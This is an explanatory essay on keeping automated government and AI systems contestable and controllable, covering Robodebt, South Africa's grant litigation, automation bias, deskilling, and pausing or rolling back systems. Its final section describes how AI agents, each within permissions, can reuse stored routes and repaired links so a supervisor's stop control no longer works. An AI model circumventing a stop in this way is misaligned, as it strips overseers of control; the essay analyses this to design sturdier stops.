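The law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income, except as a last resort in very rare circumstances. In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers had pointed out that averaging income conflicted with this rule. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the proposal put to Cabinet left out averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, so anyone who later objected to averaging was also objecting to a large budget saving.

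### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. According to Kyrou, between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted the method in about 114, so it questioned averaging in roughly four out of five of these cases.

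Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of these decisions in March 2017. He asked the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submission did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and that the method was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports on the five such rulings he made that year.

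The department neither changed its method nor appealed. A first-tier ruling settled only that case, and the tribunal did not publish it, partly for privacy. An appeal would have taken the dispute to the second tier, which usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 department staff recommended against challenging one ruling because a challenge would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department justified continuing by noting that some tribunal members still accepted the method. Its duties as a government litigant required it to mention the adverse rulings in later cases, but it did not, so each applicant had to make the argument from scratch.

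A department may reasonably think that a tribunal has misread the law. But Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, said that if the government thought so, it should have appealed to a court that could settle the question.

The Royal Commission found that nobody had passed the rulings to the department's secretary either, although the secretary, its most senior official, had a legal duty to take relevant tribunal decisions into account. The manager of the appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read a key ruling. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, though the staff had other work. Nobody needed to read them all, because a spreadsheet listing the main reason for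 each loss would have shown the same reason hundreds of times.

But better reporting might not have been enough. The department already had the lawyers' advice from 2014, and Beach thinks it was certainly clear by 2017 that there was no legal basis. Tran distinguishes evidence that never reaches the responsible people from evidence they receive and choose not to act on. Pooled complaint data can solve the first problem, but the second requires someone outside the organisation who can demand an answer.

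### What ended Robodebt, and what it cost

Lawsuits in the Federal Court finally forced the government to act. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019 with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department then reduced her debt to zero, so the court had nothing left to decide. While the case of a second Legal Aid client, Deanna Amato, was pending, the government's own Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on that basis and, with its consent, the court declared Amato's debt unlawful.

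By then the scheme had run for more than four years, and 32 months had passed since Carney's first ruling on essentially the same point. Unlike Carney's rulings, the court's order was public, and the government could not treat it as one tribunal member's opinion.

A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, began in the same month. The average Robodebt was about $4,000, too little to justify most individual lawsuits. An Australian court must approve any settlement of a class action, so the government could not end this one as it had ended Masterton's case. These are the main sums, as set out by Beach.

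| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people | At least $1.763 billion |
| Money recovered from about 381,000 of them | About $751 million |
| Compensation under the first settlement, approved in 2021 | About $112 million |
| Further compensation, agreed in 2025 and approved in June 2026 | Up to $475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs under the second settlement | Up to $73.5 million |

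InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) reports the settlements' total value as more than $2 billion. That figure appears to include refunds and the cancellation of debts people never owed. Compensation for the harm is at most $587 million.

The second settlement resulted from the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that ran from August 2022 to July 2023. It released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled in 2021. The documents supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled before that claim went to trial. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered, which works out at an average of $3,800 each before deductions. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death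 of someone close to them to which a Robodebt had contributed. The last payments are due by July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### The links Australia has added

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 56 numbered recommendations. The Australian Government accepted all of them, some only in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the previous tribunal. Kyrou matches its powers to the failures of Robodebt.

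| What went wrong | What the new law provides |
|---|---|
| The tribunal did not publish first-tier rulings | It must publish any decision that its president thinks has significant legal or policy implications |
| Nobody reported the pattern | The president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in the tribunal's cases |
| The department stayed away from hearings | The tribunal can compel an agency to attend |
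| Members reached conflicting conclusions about averaging | A senior panel can issue a guidance decision, which most members must consider in similar cases |
| The government had defunded the Administrative Review Council, which monitored the whole system, in its 2015–16 budget | The council is back, can investigate systemic problems, and has its reports tabled in Parliament |

Kyrou, who became the new tribunal's first president, is confident that these measures would have forced action on the problem in March 2017. He acknowledges that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling the case, as it did with Masterton. The arrangement also relies heavily on the president to recognise which cases matter. The council's annual report may include an agency's response to a systemic problem, but that is weaker than requiring the agency to respond.

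Agencies also have to learn from the rulings they receive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four large agencies and found that none had a public strategy for doing so. Some left tribunal cases mainly to their in-house lawyers. They learned especially little from cases that settled before a ruling, although an agency that keeps settling the same kind of case probably has a faulty rule. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on how often the tribunal overturns decisions, how often cases settle, and what the cases have in common. It also recommended that agencies then set measurable targets for improvement.

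An early test was not encouraging. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating debts affected by a different practice, income apportionment. Two months later the department publicly announced that it would continue its reviews under its own interpretation of the law, so welfare lawyers at least knew what they could challenge.

An ombudsman can investigate a pattern without waiting for the right claimant to sue, but depends on agencies to be candid. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended a legal duty on agency heads to help the Ombudsman, and a written log of its communications with the agency under investigation.

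It also recommended that departments state on their websites where they use automated decisions, explain in plain language how these work, and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. A public register can put this information in one place. Someone who receives a false debt notice will probably assume that a clerk made a mistake. If she can look up the averaging rule, she or an adviser with ten similar clients can see that the rule itself is wrong.

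### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

In South Africa, campaigners challenged the rules of a government grant directly instead of relying on individual appeals. The grant, worth 370 rand (about US$23) a month, began in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, a group the government estimated at 18.3 million. Regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications. An automated system checked each applicant's bank account and searched government databases for signs of income, and in many cases the regulations treated its result as final.

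Wits University reports that any bank deposit could count as income, including a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Like averaging, this rule replaced the figure that mattered with one that was easy to obtain. Rejected applicants could appeal only online, which was little help to those without reliable internet. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Some of those who lost the grant may not have qualified for it, so the fall does not measure the error rate.

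The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, began the case in July 2023, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants joined the challenge. They argued that the regulations irrationally and unfairly excluded millions of people who were entitled to the grant. In January 2025 the High Court agreed and declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It also found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security. The court did not hold that automated decisions are unlawful in themselves.

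Because the campaigners challenged the regulations themselves, the government could not end the case by paying one applicant, and the challenge avoided the dead end of the Robodebt appeals. The government could still appeal, however, and in South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order until the appeal is decided. The Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled its hearing for 25 August 2026, more than four years after the regulations took effect.

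### Challenging what companies build and release

An appeal requires a decision about a particular person. A company's choices about how to train a model, which uses to allow and when to release it can affect millions of people without giving any of them an individual decision to appeal. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) considers how the public could challenge such choices.

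AI companies already consult the public. Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. But the company usually chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, so it can avoid any topic that threatens its business. Voting can also miss harms to a small group, such as the speakers of a minority language, because those harms may never concern the majority. Cohen and Suzor see a place for consultation, but argue that people must also be able to contest decisions that the company did not consult them about.

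Cohen and Suzor set out three conditions for turning complaints into changes to the system. People need to be able to organise, since few individuals have the time or technical knowledge to take on an AI company. Power needs to be divided so that a company's managers are not the only judges of their own decisions. Some companies have tried to do this by placing a non-profit body above the commercial business. Challengers also need independent information, for example from audits. Cohen and Suzor accept that the right arrangements depend on how a model is used, so one that evaluates people may need different arrangements from one that generates pictures.

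A recent lawsuit meets some of these conditions. On 12 November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

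The plaintiffs are organised, and the court is independent of the companies. The plaintiffs' information looks weaker, because an executive's general warning does not establish that a particular model is dangerous. They may also struggle to show that they are entitled to sue. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs generally must have lost money or property, although an organisation can sometimes count the resources it spent on fighting the practice. If the case survives these early obstacles, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. Those documents might matter even if the plaintiffs eventually lose, since newly released documents led to the reopening of the Robodebt settlement.

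### Legitimacy laundering

A complaint channel that changes nothing may be worse than none. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a future of "legitimacy laundering", in which institutions publicly log people's objections to AI decisions and appear to review them. The reviewers are AI systems too, and almost no objection succeeds, but people do not notice. Reassured by the apparent review, they let the institutions hand still more decisions to AI.

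This is a theoretical argument, and Sahoo's simulation gives it little support. In the basic equation, people's capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks each year by 8 per cent times the share of decisions delegated to AI, plus another 9 per cent if it goes unused. With full delegation, about 16 per cent of the capacity (0.83¹⁰) is left after ten years without use, and about 43 per cent (0.92¹⁰) with regular use. Capacity can never grow in this equation, so the decline is assumed rather than found. In the simulation, complaint registers and similar measures also postpone the point of no return from about year 18 to year 25, whereas laundering should bring it closer.

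There is better evidence that procedures can win acceptance without protecting anyone. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. Abiri also draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who showed that organisations can earn deference with policies, training and review boards that change little in practice. Abiri calls this "legitimacy-washing" when it occurs in AI governance. A milder example is the Oversight Board, the court-like body that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts. The board has made Meta more transparent, but it relies on the company to provide data and act on its recommendations.

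Abiri proposes making the results of complaints visible. The institution would have to respond to substantial points and keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. People could petition for a rule change as well as for a new decision in their own case. Reviewers would have guaranteed access to the records, and the company or agency could not choose which cases reviewers hear. If Australia had kept such a register, it would eventually have listed 431 rulings that questioned averaging, but no rule changes until November 2019.

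A low success rate in the register might mean that the reviewers are biased or that the original decisions are sound. Repeated losses by the institution for the same reason are much stronger evidence of a faulty rule, especially if it neither changes the rule nor explains why it is keeping it. The register should include settlements, because otherwise an agency could hide its weakest cases by paying those claimants. It would still omit people who never appeal. Because an agency could present a trivial edit as a rule change, an ombudsman or auditor should check a sample of the entries against what the software now does.

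## Keeping people able to overrule the system and work without it

A fault can stay in the software for months after a complaint or an audit reveals it. Until the agency fixes it, the Nevada referee has to notice each time the tool cites the wrong statute and reject the draft. If the agency switches the tool off, the referee has to write rulings alone, fast enough to keep up with new appeals. An agency can have one of these capacities without the other, since its referees may read drafts critically but work too slowly without the tool, or work well alone but have no time to check drafts.

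### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU AI Act deals mainly with overruling. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. If a system identifies people remotely from physical traits, two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules, like the other high-risk duties, do not apply yet.

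Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. A referee with this bias might sign a wrong draft, or overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides how much time a referee has for each draft.

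People also sometimes overrule a system when it is right. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* describes clinicians who dismiss valid alerts, so a high rate of overruling does not by itself show good oversight.

The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require the deployer to keep the service going after a halt. The system has to stop "in a safe state", but a benefits tool can meet that requirement while thousands of claims wait.

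### Whether oversight rules excuse faulty tools

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies then legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can point to the person checking the software to defend using it when it should have rejected it. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for choices the agency and the vendor made. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the task and that evidence supports people's ability to oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the agency's case.

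Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

Nevada still has reason to keep its referees, because a check that catches a third of the wrong drafts protects the claimants in those cases. But having that check is a poor reason to accept a tool whose error rate nobody would otherwise tolerate.

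Improving the tool can make referees worse at catching its errors. Suppose the tool gets 100 of every 1,000 drafts wrong and referees catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 20 wrong rulings go out. A better version gets only ten wrong, but referees see so few errors that they pay less attention and catch only 20 per cent, so eight wrong rulings go out. Claimants as a group are better off, but the referees now catch two errors instead of 80, and they may not notice if an update makes the tool worse again.

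### How often people correct wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a language model's advice, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3 per cent.

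Those averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. The trial was small, and without an untrained group it cannot show whether the training helped. But it suggests that doctors who know about automation bias remain quite vulnerable to it.

The effort required to overrule a system also affects whether people do it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring some participants to correct the errors they flagged added only modest work, but it made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The difference in effort is much larger for the Nevada referee, who can sign a draft in seconds but could need hours to replace it. The agency could reduce this difference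 by letting referees pass doubtful drafts to a colleague without affecting their own targets.

Experts with good means of checking can be much less deferential. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) recounts a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced programmers worked on their own large software projects. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and often had to rework those heavily. They were also 19 per cent slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The programmers' willingness to reject suggestions is more likely to last, because they knew their projects in detail and could run the code to see whether it worked. A referee can check a ruling against the statute but has no comparable way to test whether it is correct.

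An agency can test how its own staff compare by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the referees reject, with a supervisor ready to stop any that get through. This would supply the evidence Green wants, but the agency would have to collect it during a pilot for it to influence the decision to buy.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

Staff need to know what a good draft looks like to reject a bad one, and they may lose that knowledge if the tool does most of the work. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

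Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, and it switched on and off automatically on different days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

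The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each search took. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would be expected if those high rates were partly due to luck. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study of medical AI with direct evidence of lost skill.

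A trial in Norway has since produced a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes between phases, not the levels, are comparable with the Polish results.

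| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The only statistically significant changes are the fall in Poland from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent and the rise in Norway from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent. The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

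In the Polish study, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although chance could explain the difference. Perhaps the workload or the mix of patients lowered detection both with and without AI. Or perhaps the doctors' own detection rate fell by six percentage points and the tool made up about half of the loss. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so any harm to patients may be smaller than the fall in detection suggests.

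Both results could also be correct. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it regularly, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is gone. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, which suggests reduced attention rather than lost knowledge. Even a temporary loss matters if staff have to work without the tool during an outage, because the outage starts when they are most used to having it.

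### The price of working without AI

Keeping AI away from staff could protect their skills, but it might leave patients worse off. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, assigned it to one or two radiologists based on the score, and marked suspicious areas.

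Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports on a trial in which AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The trial's main outcome was the rate of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. On a secondary outcome, screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. It caused no more false alarms.

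At those rates, screening without AI would miss 67 more cancers per 1,000 women with breast cancer than screening with it. A service that read 5 per cent of its mammograms without AI, to keep its radiologists in practice, would miss about three more per 1,000 than one that always used AI. Radiologists can avoid these extra misses by practising on stored mammograms whose outcomes are known. They can also read new mammograms unaided and then have the AI check them, though this gives up some of the time saved. Practising without AI is harder to do safely in colonoscopy, because a growth that the doctor misses usually stays in the patient until the next examination.

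How much patients lose when doctors work without AI depends on the doctors' experience. AI brought the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable benefit, so their patients would probably lose little if these doctors practised without it. The less experienced doctors found clearly more with AI. A rule that trainees must first learn without it would therefore disadvantage today's patients for the sake of later ones, who will rely on these doctors in 20 years.

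### A model in which lost skill does not return

If skill always recovered once people stopped using AI, an organisation could wait for signs of decline and then act. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes conditions under which waiting would fail. The paper is pure theory. It treats skill as a stock between 0 and 1 that independent work builds up and routine erodes. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the main equation is:

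change in skill = 4 × practice × skill² × (1 − skill) − (1 − practice) × skill

"Practice", also between 0 and 1, measures how much diagnosing, testing and revising people still do themselves. The first part of the equation is the skill they gain from practice, and the second is the skill they lose through disuse. The first part squares skill because Battu assumes that an hour of practice teaches more in an office that still has mentors and sound routines.

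In this example, practice is 0.85 before AI is available and 0.25 when people use it as much as possible. If practice stays below 0.5, skill declines towards zero from any starting point.

Suppose heavy use of AI has reduced an office's skill to 0.1, and the agency then cuts AI use until practice rises to 0.6. Skill keeps falling, because the gain is 0.022 and the loss is 0.040. An office with a skill of 0.3 would recover under the same policy, with a gain of 0.151 and a loss of 0.120. The threshold between decline and recovery is a skill of about 0.21. Restoring practice to 0.85 would lower the threshold to about 0.05, so even the weaker office would recover. In the model, then, a modest reduction in AI use can fail where a drastic reduction or intensive retraining would work.

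The threshold comes from the squared term. If people learn fastest when they know least, skill recovers smoothly from any level. That seems more likely for a doctor who is out of practice, while Battu's assumption fits an office where nobody is left who can teach the work. The numbers do not come from data, and the Norwegian trial doesn't test the idea, because its doctors showed no clear loss to recover from. Battu points out that whoever adopts the tool gets the productivity now but bears only part of the later harm, and so will tend to adopt too much of it. For example, an agency saves on salaries now, while claimants do most of the waiting in an outage.

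### Ways of keeping people in practice

The simplest measure is protected practice, in which staff handle a fixed share of cases without AI. Battu recommends it, but no trial has established how large the share should be. If staff in Nevada decided a random 5 per cent of appeals without the tool, the agency would also have a steady supply of independent rulings for testing the tool or a competitor's product. Staff would need some retraining after any change of model, and those who still know the underlying work should find it easier.

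People could also decide before seeing the AI's advice. The referee would record a provisional outcome and the main reason for it, then open the draft. This has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. The experiment did not measure people's skill without AI.

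A second theoretical paper on later skill, *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (Battu, 2026), compares people who get help at the start of a task with people who get the same amount after working independently for a while. In the model, early help fixes people's attention on the suggested solution before they have thought of alternatives. It leaves them more fixated afterwards than late help does if they generate alternatives faster than the fixation fades. If the fixation fades faster, early help does less lasting harm. The effect wears off in both cases, so unlike the skill model, this one has no point of no return. Battu proposes an experiment to test the prediction but reports no results, and accepts that in an emergency it may be better for everyone to settle quickly on a proven procedure.

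Requiring referees to record a provisional decision before they see the tool's draft takes time, and an agency often buys the tool to save time. It could apply the requirement to one appeal in ten and compare the provisional decisions with the signed rulings. A referee who abandons a correct first view whenever the draft differs from it needs help or a smaller caseload.

Rotation means that staff alternate between periods with and without AI. The Polish centres in effect did this, because the tool was off on some days, but unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating by the day is not enough. The Norwegian results suggest that longer periods without AI might work better, but no study has compared them with daily alternation.

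Timed drills test the whole service rather than one person. The agency withdraws the tool for a day, gives the referees a normal load, and measures how many appeals they decide and how many of those decisions a reviewer would reverse. Pilots rehearse equipment failures in simulators, where mistakes hurt nobody, and an agency can similarly use closed cases with the old rulings removed. None of the medical studies tested drills, so they don't show whether drills preserve skill. Drills are useful for measuring skill, but they should include kinds of cases the staff have not seen recently, because Battu's model predicts that lost skill stays hidden on familiar work.

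### How many trained people to keep

Drills supply the figures an agency needs to set a minimum staff. Suppose 400 appeals arrive each week, and a referee can decide 16 a week with the tool but only eight without it. With the tool, 25 referees are enough. In an outage they decide 200 a week, so after four weeks 800 appeals are waiting. When the tool returns, the referees can only keep up with new appeals, so the backlog never shrinks and every later claimant waits two weeks longer.

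With 35 referees, the agency decides 280 appeals a week during the outage and builds a backlog of 480. Once the tool is back, the referees can decide 560 a week and clear the backlog in three weeks. No claimant waits much more than a week longer than usual, which is tolerable under a 30-day limit. The agency therefore needs 35 referees, which is ten more than it uses on an ordinary day but fewer than the 50 it would take to match its usual pace without the tool. A longer outage would require more spare staff, and so would a service such as emergency medicine, where people cannot wait a week.

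Those ten salaries are an obvious target for cuts, and so are radiologists' jobs after the Swedish screening result. If a service reduced its reading staff in line with the 44 per cent saving, an outage would leave each remaining radiologist with almost 80 per cent more to read. Rohde calls this error "capability masking", in which managers see plausible output and conclude that the AI has replaced the ability behind it. They then hire fewer people, juniors stop learning the work, and nobody notices the loss until something breaks. The argument draws mostly on software development and offers no new data, but it gives agencies a reason to write a minimum number of staff into their budgets. That number should include only people who have recently passed a drill, since a referee who has signed drafts for five years may no longer be able to handle eight appeals a week alone.

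## Pausing, reversing and withdrawing a system

An agency with enough trained referees can switch off its tool, but it may need to do more. Suppose an update makes the Nevada tool cite a repealed statute, and the agency notices after three weeks, when referees have signed 1,200 rulings. Stopping the tool prevents new errors, and restoring the version before the update lets referees use it again. Neither step corrects the rulings already signed, which the agency has to recheck separately. If such faults keep appearing, the agency may want to withdraw the tool permanently.

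| Kind of withdrawal | What it leaves in place | What the agency needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the system | Past decisions, and effects already under way | A trigger, a person with authority to stop it, and a fallback |
| Returning to an earlier version | Everything the faulty version did | The old model with its instructions, settings and database |
| Undoing its effects | The software, which may still be running | A record of which version handled each case, and money for repayments |
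| Retiring it | Past decisions, and copies that other customers use | An end date, notice to users, and an archive |

### What to prepare

In a staged release, an organisation gives a new version a small share of the work and increases it only if the results are good. If the agency sends 5 per cent of its 400 weekly appeals through the updated tool, the tool handles 100 appeals in five weeks. A fault that affects one draft in 50 has an 87 per cent chance of appearing at least once in those 100 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 10 per cent chance. Small stages therefore usually reveal common faults and limit the damage, but rare faults usually reach full release.

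A trigger is a result that the organisation agrees in advance will stop the system, such as three drafts in one week that cite a repealed law. Once the system is running, its managers have a budget and a reputation to protect, and they can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand makes this harder. But a trigger works only for faults that someone thought to measure.

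A named official, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should also be responsible for acting on the trigger and able to stop the tool without convening a committee. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) propose separating the right to stop a system from the right to restart it, because stopping requires less evidence. Under their proposal, a stop that the organisation has authorised in advance for a specified risk takes effect at once and is reviewed afterwards. Restarting requires new evidence and independent approval. This is a sensible default where a pause does little harm. In a benefits office, however, a false alarm delays people's money and a slow restart prolongs the delay, so the rule works there only if staff can take over from the tool.

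Restoring the old model may not be enough to return to an earlier version, because the model may not work with changes the agency has since made to its database or instructions. The old version can also bring back faults that the update fixed. The agency should therefore rehearse the return and check that the supplier still offers the old version.

If the agency's approval of the tool expires after two years, the agency has to decide again whether to use it. Someone then has to argue for keeping the tool, rather than a critic having to argue for removing it. The end date has little effect once the agency can't practically stop using the tool.

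### What an agent has already done

Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not undo the emails it sent or the payments it made. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend that organisations decide before launch whether the effects of each kind of action are reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. Someone can reverse a reversible effect by restoring the earlier state, as when a programmer reverts an edit. A compensable effect remains, but money or a substitute can make up for it, as with a non-refundable ticket an agent bought by mistake. Someone can halt a pausable action before it takes full effect, such as a payment that the bank still allows them to cancel. An irreversible effect has none of these remedies.

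Suppose an AI agent publishes an agency's monthly appeal statistics. At 9:00 it posts the wrong file online, containing the medical details of 300 claimants, and schedules an email with the link to 2,000 subscribers for 10:00. At 9:40 an official notices, deletes the file from the website and cancels the email. The change to the web page could be reversed and the email could still be paused, but 25 people have already downloaded the file. The official can ask them to delete their copies, but she cannot make them or find out whether they passed the file on. The agency can compensate claimants for some of the harm, but it cannot make the information secret again.

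The agency's log would record a successful deletion, but Shi and DiFranzo warn against judging an undo by the command alone. They want organisations to describe "undo" in terms of its consequences. In their example, reverting a local file does not retract a release.

An action's class also depends partly on design. The agency could have held each file for an hour before publication while a second person checked it, which would have made the action pausable with very little extra effort. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. They would not require approval for every step, because people who get constant approval requests stop reading them.

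Public descriptions of agents rarely explain how to repair a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical guides and other documents. Forty clearly described how agents use tools, but only two clearly described a way to recover from an agent's actions. Retrying a failed task did not count, since sending a second email does not withdraw the first. The sample was not representative, one person classified most of the documents, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

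### Closing every route to the effect

Han and Boyle use a delivery business run by AI agents to show how a stop control can become ineffective without anyone disabling it. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every delivery needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can stop deliveries in a region by withholding its routes.

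Over time, the checkers keep verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. Deliveries speed up, and every agent stays within its permissions. When the supervisor closes a region again, vehicles keep entering it because a checker has passed a stored route to a dispatcher over a repaired link. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer keeps vehicles out of the region.

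It is more reliable to check orders at the point of dispatch. The software that sends out vehicles rejects any order without a current authorisation for the region, wherever the dispatcher got the route. But this works only if every dispatch goes through the check. If the company later lets dispatchers delegate their authority to another program that contacts drivers directly, vehicles can enter the region again.

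Han and Boyle set two conditions for a usable stop. The worst-case chance that the prohibited effect still occurs must not exceed a ceiling, and the useful service that continues must not fall below a floor. Suppose the ceiling is 1 per cent and the floor is 90 per cent of normal deliveries to other regions. The options might then compare as follows, using invented figures:

| Stop | Chance that a vehicle enters the closed region | Deliveries elsewhere | Meets both conditions? |
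|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes, at first | 0.5% | 98% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, after the agents adapt | 60% | 98% | No |
| Dispatch gate | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Shutting everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

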